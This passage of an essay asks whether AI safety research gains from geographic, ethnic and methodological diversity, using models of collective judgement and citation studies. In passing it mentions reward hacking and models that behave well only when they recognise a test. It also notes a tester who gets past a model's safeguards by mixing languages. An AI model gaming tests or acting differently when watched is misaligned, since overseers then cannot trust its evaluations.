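They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In their account, recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might find the community through a forum, choose a career on its advice, and then read its research while working at a technology company. Members move into industry, universities and government and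 take the community's ideas with them.

This suggests that people can disperse without their ideas becoming more varied. Ahmed and colleagues were writing about dispersal across institutions, but the same could happen across countries. The study is weaker evidence that members of the community think alike, because researchers in many fields share forums, prizes and career paths and still argue fiercely.

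Ahmed herself gave some reasons for doubt when she spoke to Justin Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. People could evidently take part in the effective altruist community without agreeing with it. She had met people wearing its merchandise who told her they rejected some of the ideas but liked the community. She also described computer science professors who treated money from FTX's Future Fund as just another grant and didn't ask what its founders believed.

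She also reported seeing forum users suggest that people leave out, or play down, a project's connection to effective altruism. A policymaker could then easily mistake advice from a single source for independent agreement between, say, a think tank and a university. (Ahmed is a critic of the field, and told Hendrix that its urgency was "manufactured".)

### Whether the courses change people's minds

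The evidence on how the courses affect beliefs is only anecdotal. One participant, who planned to look for safety work, wrote on a blog that their estimate of the chance of disaster had risen from 10% to 50%. The participant might have learned something true, or simply read many frightening arguments in a short time. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes people who leave discussions confused but believing the conclusions.

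Another participant, who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, wrote *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course*. This writer most valued the course's treatment of AI as a problem of incentives, coordination and institutional capacity. Someone with that job would already know a good deal about weak institutions. The course may have taught the writer a standard view, or a way to connect local experience to AI.

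No published study seems to have measured the beliefs of BlueDot, ARENA or MATS participants both before and after the programs. Without one, nobody can tell whether the courses make people from different countries think more alike or mainly attract people who already agree. BlueDot could run such a study cheaply by asking applicants a few specific questions about their views, asking again a year later, and comparing the people it admitted with similar applicants it turned away. If answers from Nairobi and London moved closer together only among those admitted, the course would be a likely cause.

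### Seeing other people's answers

Experiments on social influence give some idea of what to expect. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as Switzerland's population density. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Some saw no one else's answers, while the rest saw either the group's average or everyone's individual estimates.

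Students who saw each other's answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but the group's collective estimate became no more accurate. An outsider who asked this group for advice would have found firm agreement and had no way to know that it came from copying.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more encouraging result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They put 1,360 people into online groups that estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal. In decentralised groups, where everyone had the same number of contacts, estimates also became less varied, but the group average moved closer to the truth. People with good first guesses tended to revise them less, so they pulled the others towards them. In centralised groups, where one person was connected to everyone, the average moved towards that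 person's guess whether it was good or bad.

AI safety training has some features of both centralised and decentralised networks. A Zoom group of eight people who all speak is fairly decentralised. But if thousands of such groups read the same essay by Karnofsky, he is in much the same position as the person at the centre of a centralised network. A forum also gives some writers far more readers than others. On this evidence, courses would do better to vary the readings between groups, or to have participants write down their own view before they see an expert's.

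The comparison is imperfect. People can guess the calories in a meal from experience, and the experimenters knew the right answer. A newcomer may have no informed opinion about whether an AI system would deceive its developers, so reading an expert could improve her view a great deal. People who refuse to change their minds about AI risk may be stubborn rather than well informed, and then the mechanism that helped Becker's groups would fail.

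### AI research tools

Researchers in different places now also use the same AI assistants, which could make their work more alike even if they never take the same course. BlueDot has published a post advising participants in its research sprint to "vibe-code" their projects, which means having an AI model write most of the program.

The broadest evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), in which Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. But research with AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

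A reduction of under 5% is small, and scientists who take up AI probably differ from others in ambition and resources. The study also counted older kinds of machine learning, so most of the papers predate current chatbots. It didn't look at AI safety separately.

Chatbots may narrow research more directly when people ask them what to study. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model propose research ideas. Expert reviewers rated its best ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but of every 4,000 ideas it produced on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. Engineers in Nairobi and London could therefore receive the same idea, and it could look original to each of them. Newer models may produce fewer duplicates, and an engineer who describes a problem she has seen in Nairobi should get different suggestions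 from one who just asks for a good safety project.

### The case for shared basics

Defenders of the common curriculum think that people can't disagree usefully until they know what the others have said. Someone who has never heard of reward hacking (a model finding a way to score well without doing the task) may spend a year rediscovering it, or write a critique that experts dismiss because it misunderstands a basic term. If she has done the same reading as the people she criticises, they have less excuse to ignore her. Longino's conditions for good criticism include shared standards, and a course is one way to provide them.

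Some work by BlueDot participants fits this defence. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists titles describing an attempt to reproduce a study of AI persuasion by the safety organisation FAR.AI, and an audit of a test for sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear). These newcomers used their training to check other people's results. Another project tested activation probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, on Indonesian text. The method is standard, but a researcher who speaks only English would be less likely to try it on Indonesian.

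People can also draw different conclusions from the same reading. BlueDot Impact's podcast of course readings, *BlueDot Narrated*, includes "The Intelligence Curse" by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. They argue that states and companies could stop caring about ordinary people once AI does all the work, much as governments with oil money can neglect their citizens. A Nigerian economist might know from experience where the comparison with oil fails, but she can only correct it if she has read the essay.

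Experienced researchers don't all end up with the same views. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with experts in 2023 and 2024, found more dissent from the field's standard views than the interviewer expected. But experienced researchers have had years to develop their own opinions, and they entered the field before BlueDot taught most of its 10,000 participants.

The defence of shared courses is most convincing for definitions, techniques and past results, because not knowing these mostly wastes researchers' time. It is weaker for judgements about which threats matter most, because a beginner can learn what reward hacking is without learning to rank it above discrimination. A course could teach the concept and leave the ranking open, for example by asking a group in Nairobi to write its own list of threats before it sees BlueDot's.

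## When does a mix of views make a group more accurate?

Researchers in Nairobi and London might take the same courses and still see AI risk differently. Their mix of views benefits the field only if it brings the field's conclusions closer to the truth. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have used simple models to work out when this happens. In most of these models, a mix of views helps, but only under conditions that parts of AI safety research don't meet.

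### Averaging different guesses

Suppose three people guess how many of 100 dangerous requests a model will refuse, and the true number is 50. If the field averages their guesses, a simple equation gives its error. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the guesses − variance of the guesses

In symbols, if the *n* guesses are *x*ᵢ, their average is *c* and the truth is *θ*, then (*c* − *θ*)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − *θ*)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − *c*)². This follows because each person's error is the difference between their guess and the average plus the difference between the average and the truth. When we square this sum and average over everyone, the cross term disappears, because the differences between the guesses and their average add up to zero.

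| Guesses | Average guess | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 44, 48 | 44 | 46.67 | 10.67 | 36 |
| 40, 44, 60 | 48 | 78.67 | 74.67 | 4 |
| 40, 44, 90 | 58 | 578.67 | 514.67 | 64 |

Replacing the 48 with a 60 swaps a guess that was off by 2 for one that is off by 10. The members are now less accurate on average, but the group is much more accurate because the high guess offsets the low ones. Replacing the 60 with a 90 adds far more variety but makes the group less accurate than it was at the start.

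People often forget that adding variety can make a group's average answer worse. *Parallel axes and wise crowds*, a derivation of the theorem on a personal website, concludes "The more variance, the better" and recommends devil's advocates. But the group's error also depends on the average individual error, and a change that raises the variance usually changes that too. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) gives the correct version: if two sets of answers are equally far from the truth on average, the more varied set has the more accurate mean. A researcher from a new city therefore improves the group's average answer if she tends to err in the opposite direction from her colleagues, and not by too much. If she errs in the same direction but further, she adds variety and makes the average answer worse.

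The theorem is also a poor reason for people to give up their own opinions. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a LessWrong post, objects to using it as an argument for modesty. In the group that guessed 40, 44 and 48, the average was wrong by 6, but the best guesser was wrong by only 2. The average guess beats the typical member's guess, but someone with good evidence that she knows more than the others may do better to ignore them.

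### Counting judges who share errors

The earlier example of ten reviewers compared completely independent errors with completely shared ones. Page's slides include a formula for the cases in between. The expected squared error of the average of *n* judges' estimates is *B*² + Var/*n* + Cov × (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *B* is the judges' average bias, Var is how much a typical judge's error varies, and Cov is how much two judges' errors vary together.

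If the judges have no bias and are equally reliable, and every pair has the same correlation of errors, *ρ*, it follows that *n* judges are as accurate together as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.1, ten judges count as about 5 independent ones, a hundred as about 9, and a thousand as about 10. Adding more judges then barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 10 here. A correlation of 0.1 is also easy to miss. If errors follow a bell curve, two judges with this correlation err in the same direction about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for independent judges.

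Now suppose the field has two very large hubs, Berkeley and Nairobi. Errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each hub and a lower one between them. If Nairobi's judgements get a share *w* of the weight and the correlation between hubs is *r*, the effective number is 1 / (0.1*w*² + 0.1(1 − *w*)² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r*). These values are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlations in AI safety:

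| Correlation between hubs | Weight on Nairobi | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | 16.7 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 10 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 11.7 |

If two hubs have equal weight and their errors are fairly separate, they count as about two-thirds more independent judges than one hub. The gain disappears if shared courses raise the correlation between the hubs to 0.1, and most of it disappears if funders and senior researchers mostly ignore Nairobi. Ten equally weighted hubs, with correlations between them as low as in the first case, would count as about 36 independent judges, so the gain could be considerable if the field spread out and listened to every hub.

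New hubs will probably have less experienced researchers at first. If squared errors in Nairobi were twice as large as in Berkeley, an equally weighted average of the two would still be as good as about 11 independent Berkeley judges, slightly better than Berkeley alone. If they were three times as large, the figure would drop to about 8.5, but giving Nairobi only about a fifth of the weight would raise it to about 11.5.

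None of this reduces the bias term. If researchers everywhere expect powerful AI ten years too early, the average forecast is ten years too early no matter how many researchers there are. It would also be hard to tell from experience whether a field had the lower or the higher correlation. Two judges err in the same direction 50.6% of the time at a correlation of 0.02 and 53% of the time at the higher one, so one would need their answers to a great many questions to notice the difference. Replication data from biomedicine, which a later section covers, are probably the closest thing to a real measurement of the correlation.

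Errors can become correlated even if everybody reasons perfectly. Kevin Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) explains this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private, then announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth, you draw two blue and one red, and the three people before you all said red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your draw, and the second person's announcement makes red slightly more likely. Red is therefore the better guess for you and for everyone after you, and a hundred people can end up agreeing because of the first one or two draws. Researchers in a distant city add independent evidence only if they reach a conclusion before hearing what researchers in the hub think, or report what they saw as well as what they concluded.

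### The Hong-Page theorem

Much research looks for better methods, which nobody can find by averaging people's views. Lu Hong and Page studied this kind of problem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) and concluded that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individuals. This result is often shortened to "diversity trumps ability".

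*The Logic of Diversity* explains the idea with solvers who take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. They are like a group looking for the highest point in a foggy mountain range, where each person has their own way of finding higher ground and stops when it no longer works. If the best climbers all use similar methods, they get stuck on the same minor peak. Weaker climbers with different methods can get further, because one may find a way up from where another got stuck.

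The theorem makes these assumptions:

- There is a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and exactly one is best.
- A solver never moves to a worse solution, and trying the same solver twice in a row achieves nothing more.
- Every solver sometimes fails to reach the best solution.
- At any solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move the group on.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

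Hong and Page then draw solvers at random from the pool, and the same solver can be drawn many times. They prove that for some group size, a random group will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers from a much larger random draw.

A random group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best ones, but the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this result has almost no content. She imagined a pool of six solvers, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by 50 throws will almost certainly include all six (the chance is about 99.9%). The 50 best solvers from 10,000 throws will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best one. By assumption, all six solvers together always succeed, while one solver and its copies sometimes fail. The random group therefore wins, but only because it contains every solver, including the best.

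Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring. An employer can't hire 50 copies of the best applicant, and 50 real people with similar training would divide the work instead of all doing the same thing. The theorem also doesn't apply to a random team that includes only part of the pool, as teams usually do.

She also found a technical error. The theorem needs a further assumption that no two solutions have the same value. Otherwise, if A and B are mediocre solutions of equal value, one solver can move the group from A to B and another can move it back, so the group can keep moving without making progress.

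### Diversity or randomness

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which doesn't depend on copies. They arranged 2,000 numbers in a circle, each with a random value. Each solver had a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13, and moved forward by one of these steps whenever that led to a higher value. A group of ten solvers chosen at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better than a group of the ten best.

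Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness, since computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve a search. She built groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, which compares each pair of solvers position by position. These groups did worse than the median random group.

Two philosophical replies followed. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Daniel Kuehn called her criticisms of the theorem "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to its validity and said she didn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics, but he found her discussion of randomisation valuable. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Singer defended diversity as the explanation and argued that her objection shows that diversity needs to be defined and measured more clearly.

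Thompson's own example supports Singer on this point. She published the step sizes of her ten best solvers and of one random group. The ten best used only 10 of the 20 possible step sizes between them, while the random ten used 19. Her diversity scores barely reflect this difference, at 120 for the best group and 131 for the random one, out of a possible 135. Her measure treats the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, though they contain the same steps, so a group can get the maximum score with only ten step sizes. The random group's wider variety of steps explains its success much more naturally than randomness itself does.

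The simulation is still a weak basis for advice about real teams. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated and analysed the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when. The values around the circle are random, so finding one good solution doesn't help you find another, whereas in most research expertise helps because similar problems tend to have similar solutions.

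Even on the most generous reading, the result is about variety of method. The University of Michigan's announcement of the research, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, says that diversity meant cognitive diversity, not necessarily identity diversity. Page, in *Making the Difference*, attributes the benefit to tools that achieve more together than separately. Under the theorem, a researcher in Nairobi who uses the same tools as her colleagues in Berkeley adds no diversity.

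The theorem also requires everybody to recognise a better solution when they see one. Red-teaming often meets this condition. If a tester in Jakarta gets past a model's safeguards by mixing two languages, her colleagues in London can run the same prompt, see that it works and build on it. Research on whether a model is scheming usually doesn't meet it, because experts disagree about what would count as progress. The assumption that someone in the pool can improve on any solution short of the best one is demanding too. If nobody in the field has thought about caste, shuffling its members into new teams won't produce a test for caste bias, so the field would need to bring in someone who has.

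### When knowing less helps a group

Results travel faster between people who work together, as defenders of hubs point out, but Zollman found in a simple model that this can make a group less reliable. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. They give the new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one.

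Suppose the new treatment is better, but by chance both trials point slightly the other way. If all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now favours the new treatment, so nobody tests it again and the group never discovers its mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have given the new treatment a 56% chance of being better and run another trial.

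Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. He compared three patterns of communication:

- In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees only the results of two neighbours.
- In a wheel, one member of the ring also exchanges results with everybody else.
- In a complete network, everybody sees everything.

In 10,000 runs for each group size, the cycle settled on the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network, which was the fastest. Among all possible networks of up to six people, those with fewer links were generally slower but more reliable.

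Sparse networks are more reliable because a run of bad luck affects only a few people. In networks of six researchers, disappointing results led about four times as many people to change treatment in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still testing the better treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

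In a later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman found that researchers with extreme initial beliefs can protect a group in the same way, because a few bad results don't change their minds. But if researchers are both stubborn and poorly informed about each other's work, they may never agree. The best group in his model disagrees long enough to test both options properly and then agrees.

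His main historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, but his method was unsuitable for detecting them. Doctors supposedly all read Palmer's paper, were misled by it, and gave up on bacteria as a cause until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the one responsible for most ulcers.

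Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked the account against the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper. They found that doctors had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong microbes and couldn't replicate each other's findings, while treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues think it may be hard to find any good historical case of scientists going wrong because they shared too much.

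### Only hard problems

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulation with a wider range of settings. In his version, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, a difference that researchers could easily miss. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the new treatment's success rate to 51%, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below 2 percentage points in groups of ten who each ran 1,000 trials per round. At 52.5% and above, the cycle had no advantage.

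They found that sparse communication helps noticeably only in a small range of hard cases, where the two options are very close and there are relatively few researchers and small batches of data. Otherwise it only slows researchers down. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle found the better treatment every time but took 1,977 rounds on average, while the complete network found it 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds. If a round lasted a month, the cycle would need about 165 years and the complete network less than two. This is an extreme comparison, because real groups of researchers have many more links than a cycle, but few people would accept a delay anywhere near that long to gain 0.9 percentage points of accuracy.

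Under other assumptions, more communication makes a group more reliable. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. If they do this often enough, a complete network outperforms a cycle. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner found that well-connected groups also do better in a model where some participants try to sway the rest towards a conclusion they favour. Their model could matter for AI safety, where companies that sell AI models also publish research on how safe they are.

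Experiments with people give the original idea some support. Zollman's 2025 survey describes several in which volunteers searched for the best of many options, and groups with limited information sometimes did better because their members tried more varied things. In another experiment, people estimated quantities, and those in a "small-world" network of clusters with a few links between them made smaller errors than people who could all see each other's answers. Several research hubs that exchange occasional visitors would form a similar network. But according to the survey, variety of opinion or behaviour brings little benefit on easy problems, and variety of opinion is related to demographic diversity in complicated ways.

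### Which kind of problem AI safety has

Some questions in AI safety are easy in the sense of these models. A team that wants to know which of two filters blocks more requests for bomb-making instructions can run thousands of prompts overnight. The results will be clear, and everyone else should see them as soon as possible, because keeping teams apart would only leave some of them using the worse filter for longer.

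Questions about catastrophic risk look much harder. Few people seem to work on any one of them, judging by how rare these topics were in the safety papers that Silva and Oduro collected. Nobody can collect data on how a much more capable system would behave, and two training methods might look equally good on current models even if one would fail badly on later ones. Zollman's model is more likely to fit this part of AI safety than any other, because a few discouraging results could plausibly lead a small, close-knit field to abandon a good idea.

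But his model also assumes that experiments point the right way on average, which may not be true of safety tests. If an AI system behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, every team that runs the standard test will get the same misleading result, even if the teams never talk to each other. Researchers would need a different kind of test, which is an argument for variety of method.

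It is also unclear whether distance makes the network sparse in the way the model describes. In the model, unconnected researchers never see each other's results directly, but an AI safety researcher in Nairobi can read a paper from Berkeley on the day it appears. Distance mostly cuts people off from lunchtime conversation and news of unpublished failures. A field spread over ten cities might therefore still work like a complete network for published results, while losing some of the informal warnings that save people time.

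Speed matters more in AI safety than in many other fields. If powerful AI is a few years away, a slightly better chance of reaching the right answer helps little if the answer comes too late. People who expect it in several decades can accept more isolation between hubs. The people most worried about short timelines therefore have the weakest reason to want separate hubs of this kind, though they may still want several teams testing different ideas at once.

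Rosenstock and colleagues point out that isolating researchers is an odd remedy for a shortage of good data, because it denies them some of the data that exist. They would rather have a few researchers keep testing an unpopular option, or require more evidence before dropping one. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue that many such measures work for the same reason: they keep different solutions under consideration while the group is still deciding. A funder could support a team for three years to pursue an approach that most of the field has given up on, and let it see everybody else's results. The team could do this in Berkeley, but might find it easier in a place where its members' friends, housemates and future employers don't all think they are wasting their time. None of these models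 includes that kind of pressure.

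## Do international and ethnically mixed teams produce better science?

In the models, researchers share results without misunderstandings, travel or arguments about who is in charge. Real teams have all of these problems, so people from different backgrounds might lose more from working together than they gain. Researchers have tested this on millions of published papers, mostly by checking whether papers by mixed teams get more citations than papers by teams whose members are alike. They usually do, but this may be because more people have heard of them.

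### American papers

In *Collaborating with People Like Me*, Freeman and Huang (2015) studied over 2.5 million papers that US-based authors published between 1985 and 2008. They inferred each author's ethnicity from their name. People wrote with others of similar ethnicity more often than chance would predict. This tendency to work and associate with people like oneself is called homophily. If 10% of authors had Chinese names, for example, and everyone chose partners at random, about 1% of two-author papers would have two Chinese names.

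Papers by authors of similar ethnicity appeared in less-cited journals and received fewer citations. Experience may explain part of this. *Ethnic Patterns in Scientific Collaboration*, Gorman's summary of the research, reports that authors with more previous papers were less likely to write with someone of their own ethnicity, and experienced authors probably get more citations in any team. But Freeman and Huang's 2014 working paper of the same title found that the difference remained among authors with similar publishing records. It could still come from something those records don't show, such as an unusually promising idea, which may make it easier for a scientist to attract partners of every background.

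Papers with authors in more locations also got more citations, which Freeman and Huang took as a sign that diversity of location helps science. But all these authors worked in the United States, so the finding covers teams split between, say, Berkeley and Boston, and can't show what a researcher in Nairobi would add. Papers with longer reference lists got more citations too. Big, well-funded projects may simply have more locations, references and citations. Lin and colleagues also found that distant teams got more citations, though their work was less likely to be disruptive.

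### Ethnicity compared with other differences

*The preeminence of ethnic diversity in scientific collaboration* (AlShebli, Rahwan and Woon, 2018) compares ethnicity with four other ways in which co-authors can differ: discipline, gender, affiliation and length of research career. The full dataset has over 9 million papers, but the comparison of teams uses 1,045,401 of them, from 24 subfields.

AlShebli and colleagues scored a team's ethnic diversity as the chance that two random picks from its author list have different ethnicities, where the same author can be picked twice. The score is 0 if all the authors have the same ethnicity, 0.5 for a team of four split evenly between two ethnicities, and 0.75 if all four have different ethnicities. The researchers then counted each paper's citations in its first five years.

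Subfields with more ethnically diverse teams had more citations per paper, with a correlation of 0.77. This is much stronger than the correlations in Wallrich and colleagues' review of team diversity, but it compares 24 subfield averages rather than individual teams. A subfield that is both more international and more heavily cited than another will add to the correlation even if mixed teams do no better than other teams within either subfield.

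AlShebli and colleagues also made more informative comparisons within eight broad fields, controlling for university ranking, the authors' earlier citations, year of publication and number of authors. Of the five measures, only ethnic diversity had a statistically significant positive association with citations in every field. In engineering and computer science, the field closest to AI safety, an even split between two ethnicities was associated with about 3.7 more citations than a single ethnicity.

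Of the five measures, affiliation is the closest to location, and AlShebli and colleagues use it as a proxy for where authors work. Affiliation and discipline had the weakest correlations with citations overall. In engineering and computer science, teams from more institutions got slightly fewer citations, but the difference could be due to chance. On these figures, an AI safety organisation that wanted more citations would do better to hire people of different ethnicities into one office than to open a second office. But affiliation is a crude measure of location, because Berkeley and Stanford count as different institutions even though both are in the Bay Area.

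The title's claim that ethnicity is pre-eminent is also questionable. Disciplinary diversity had a larger estimated effect than ethnic diversity in seven of the eight fields, although its estimates were less precise and three of the eight could have been due to chance. The same increase in score may also represent a bigger change in a real team for one kind of diversity than for another. Still, these results don't give much reason to prefer a mix of ethnicities to a mix of disciplines.

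In one of two further attempts to isolate the effect of ethnicity, AlShebli and colleagues shuffled ethnicities at random between authors of papers with the same subfield, year and team size. The citation advantage of diverse teams almost disappeared, which they took as evidence that ethnic diversity caused the advantage. But the advantage would also disappear if it came from something associated with ethnic diversity, such as having co-authors abroad, because shuffling breaks that association. The test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't separate ethnicity from these other possible causes.

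In the other, they matched diverse papers with similar but less diverse ones. The matched papers had the same or nearly the same year, number of authors, field, university ranking and earlier impact of their authors. They also compared scientists whose collaborators were ethnically varied with scientists whose collaborators were not. The table shows how many more citations the more diverse group received:

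| Groups compared | Papers | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least diverse 10% | 10.63% | 47.67% |
| Most and least diverse 20% | 10.22% | 43.54% |
| Most and least diverse 30% | 4.93% | 28.75% |
| Most and least diverse 40% | 5.14% | 23.86% |
| More and less diverse halves | 3.37% | 15.77% |

The top row, which people usually quote, compares the two extremes. For papers, the more diverse half has an advantage of only about 3% over the less diverse half.

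The figures for scientists are weaker evidence, although they look more impressive. AlShebli and colleagues matched scientists on discipline, university ranking, length of career and number of collaborators, but not on how well known they already were. A famous scientist can attract collaborators from everywhere and would be cited often whoever those collaborators were. Neither comparison accounted for the countries where people worked, so some of the advantage of ethnically mixed teams could come from their being international.

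### Better ideas or more readers

Mixed teams might get more citations because they have better ideas, or because more people come across their work. The second possibility is called the audience effect. Suppose a paper is relevant to 100 researchers in the United States and 100 in Kenya, and that in each country 10% of them cite it if an author works there and 4% if not. A paper from Berkeley alone gets 14 citations, while an equally good paper with authors in Berkeley and Nairobi gets 20.

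Researchers tested both explanations on 171,167 co-authored papers published from 2008 to 2012 in nanoscience, ecology, and information and library science. They used software to sort authors' names into 39 ethnic groups. They measured audience by the ethnic diversity of the people who cited each paper, and novelty by whether the paper cited new combinations of journals. They also controlled for the number of countries the authors came from, the size of those countries, and how far apart they were.

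These are their estimates for nanoscience, using citations from the first three years:

| Route from ethnic diversity to citations | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Through a more diverse audience | 0.299 × 0.287 = 0.086 |
| Through greater novelty | 0.018 × 0.004 = 0.0001 |
| Directly | −0.030 |
| Total | 0.056 |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much papers typically differ. In the first row, a paper with one standard deviation more ethnic diversity has 0.299 standard deviations more audience diversity, and each standard deviation of audience diversity goes with 0.287 standard deviations more citations. Multiplying the two figures gives the effect of ethnic diversity on citations through the audience. The total effect is small. Even without the controls for country it was only 0.065, so ethnic diversity accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in citations.

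The other two fields gave similar results. With the controls, the largest total over six years of citations was 0.087, in information and library science. In all three fields, the audience explained far more of the link than novelty did. Once the researchers accounted for both, ethnic diversity had no effect on citations or a slightly negative one, perhaps because people from different backgrounds found it harder to communicate.

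This seems to favour the audience effect, but the measure of audience is partly circular. Only people who cite a paper count as its audience, and a paper with two citations can't have as varied an audience as one with a hundred, so citations produce some of the diversity that is supposed to explain them. The researchers thought this wasn't a serious problem, partly because few of the papers had no citations, but it also affects papers with only a few. Any effect of novelty may also have been hard to detect, because many papers scored zero on it.

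The timing of citations is better evidence for an audience effect. Ethnic diversity was more closely linked to citations over three years than over six. We would expect this if mixed teams get early attention from several communities and the rest of the field eventually catches up. If mixed teams had better ideas, the link should grow stronger over time, because people often take years to recognise the value of an original paper.

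Names are also an unreliable guide to how people think. Two Americans with Chinese and Italian surnames may have grown up on the same street and had the same teachers. The software also divided Europe into finer groups than Africa or Asia, so it could count a Dane and an Italian as different but a Nigerian and a Ghanaian as the same. Lerback and colleagues (2020) instead used authors' self-reported race and ethnicity and got the opposite result, with more diverse teams based in the United States having lower acceptance rates and fewer citations in the journals of the American Geophysical Union. The study covered only one organisation's journals, and reviewers may have been biased against some authors, but it shows that the usual finding may depend on the field or on how researchers measure ethnicity.

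### Unusual pairs of journals

To find out whether mixed teams have more original ideas, researchers need a measure of originality that doesn't depend on how often a paper is cited. The usual measure is based on the paper's own references. Each journal represents a body of knowledge, and a paper counts as novel if it cites journals that other papers rarely cite together.

Suppose that in one year, papers cite a machine-learning journal and a primatology journal together 4 times. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, researchers shuffle all the citations in the database, usually ten times. If the pair appears an average of 20 times in the shuffled versions, with a standard deviation of 4, its score is (4 − 20) / 4 = −4, which means the pair is much rarer than expected by chance. A machine-learning journal and a statistics journal might appear together 900 times when 300 would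 be expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 50, for a score of +12.

A paper that cites five journals has ten pairs of journals. Researchers use the 10th-percentile score among these pairs to measure the paper's novelty, and the paper counts as highly novel if that score is below zero. For example, a paper would qualify if two of its ten pairs scored −4 and the rest were positive. The median score measures how conventional the paper is, so a paper that adds a few unusual sources to a mostly ordinary list can be both novel and conventional.

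In *International Research Collaboration* (2018; published in *Research Policy* in 2019), Wagner, Whetsell and Mukherjee applied this measure to about 840,000 papers from 2005. Papers with authors in more countries were slightly less novel and slightly more conventional, even compared with papers in the same field with the same numbers of authors and references. The researchers had expected the opposite, because international teams should have access to a wider range of ideas. Papers with authors in more countries were still cited more, with about four more citations for each extra country.

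About 35% of all the papers were highly novel, and one extra country would lower that to roughly 34%. With hundreds of thousands of papers, even a difference this small is statistically significant. The study gives no sign that working with people abroad makes scientists more original, but the difference is too small to conclude that it makes them unoriginal.

Wagner and colleagues found that international papers were less novel in each year from 2001 to 2004, though the 2004 difference could have been chance. They found the same pattern in a second database. In six specialties they examined separately, from astrophysics to virology, international papers were never significantly more novel. International papers were more novel in the arts and humanities, but that sample was small and many papers in those subjects have no reference list to score.

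Wagner and colleagues suggest that international teams might be less original because working across time zones takes effort, people may defer to a lead author instead of arguing, and tacit knowledge is hard to share online. They also suspect that having to work in English limits discussion, but their own figures offer little support for this. Papers by authors from countries with no language in common were very slightly more novel than other papers.

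None of these reasons explains why international papers get more citations. Wagner and colleagues think an audience effect almost certainly contributes, but they would expect it to fade quickly, and the citation advantage lasts a long time. They therefore suggest that reputation also plays a role. Researchers try to work with well-known people, who can choose partners from all over the world, and others then cite the paper because of the names on it. This could account for much of the advantage even if the international team did no better research than its members would have done at home.

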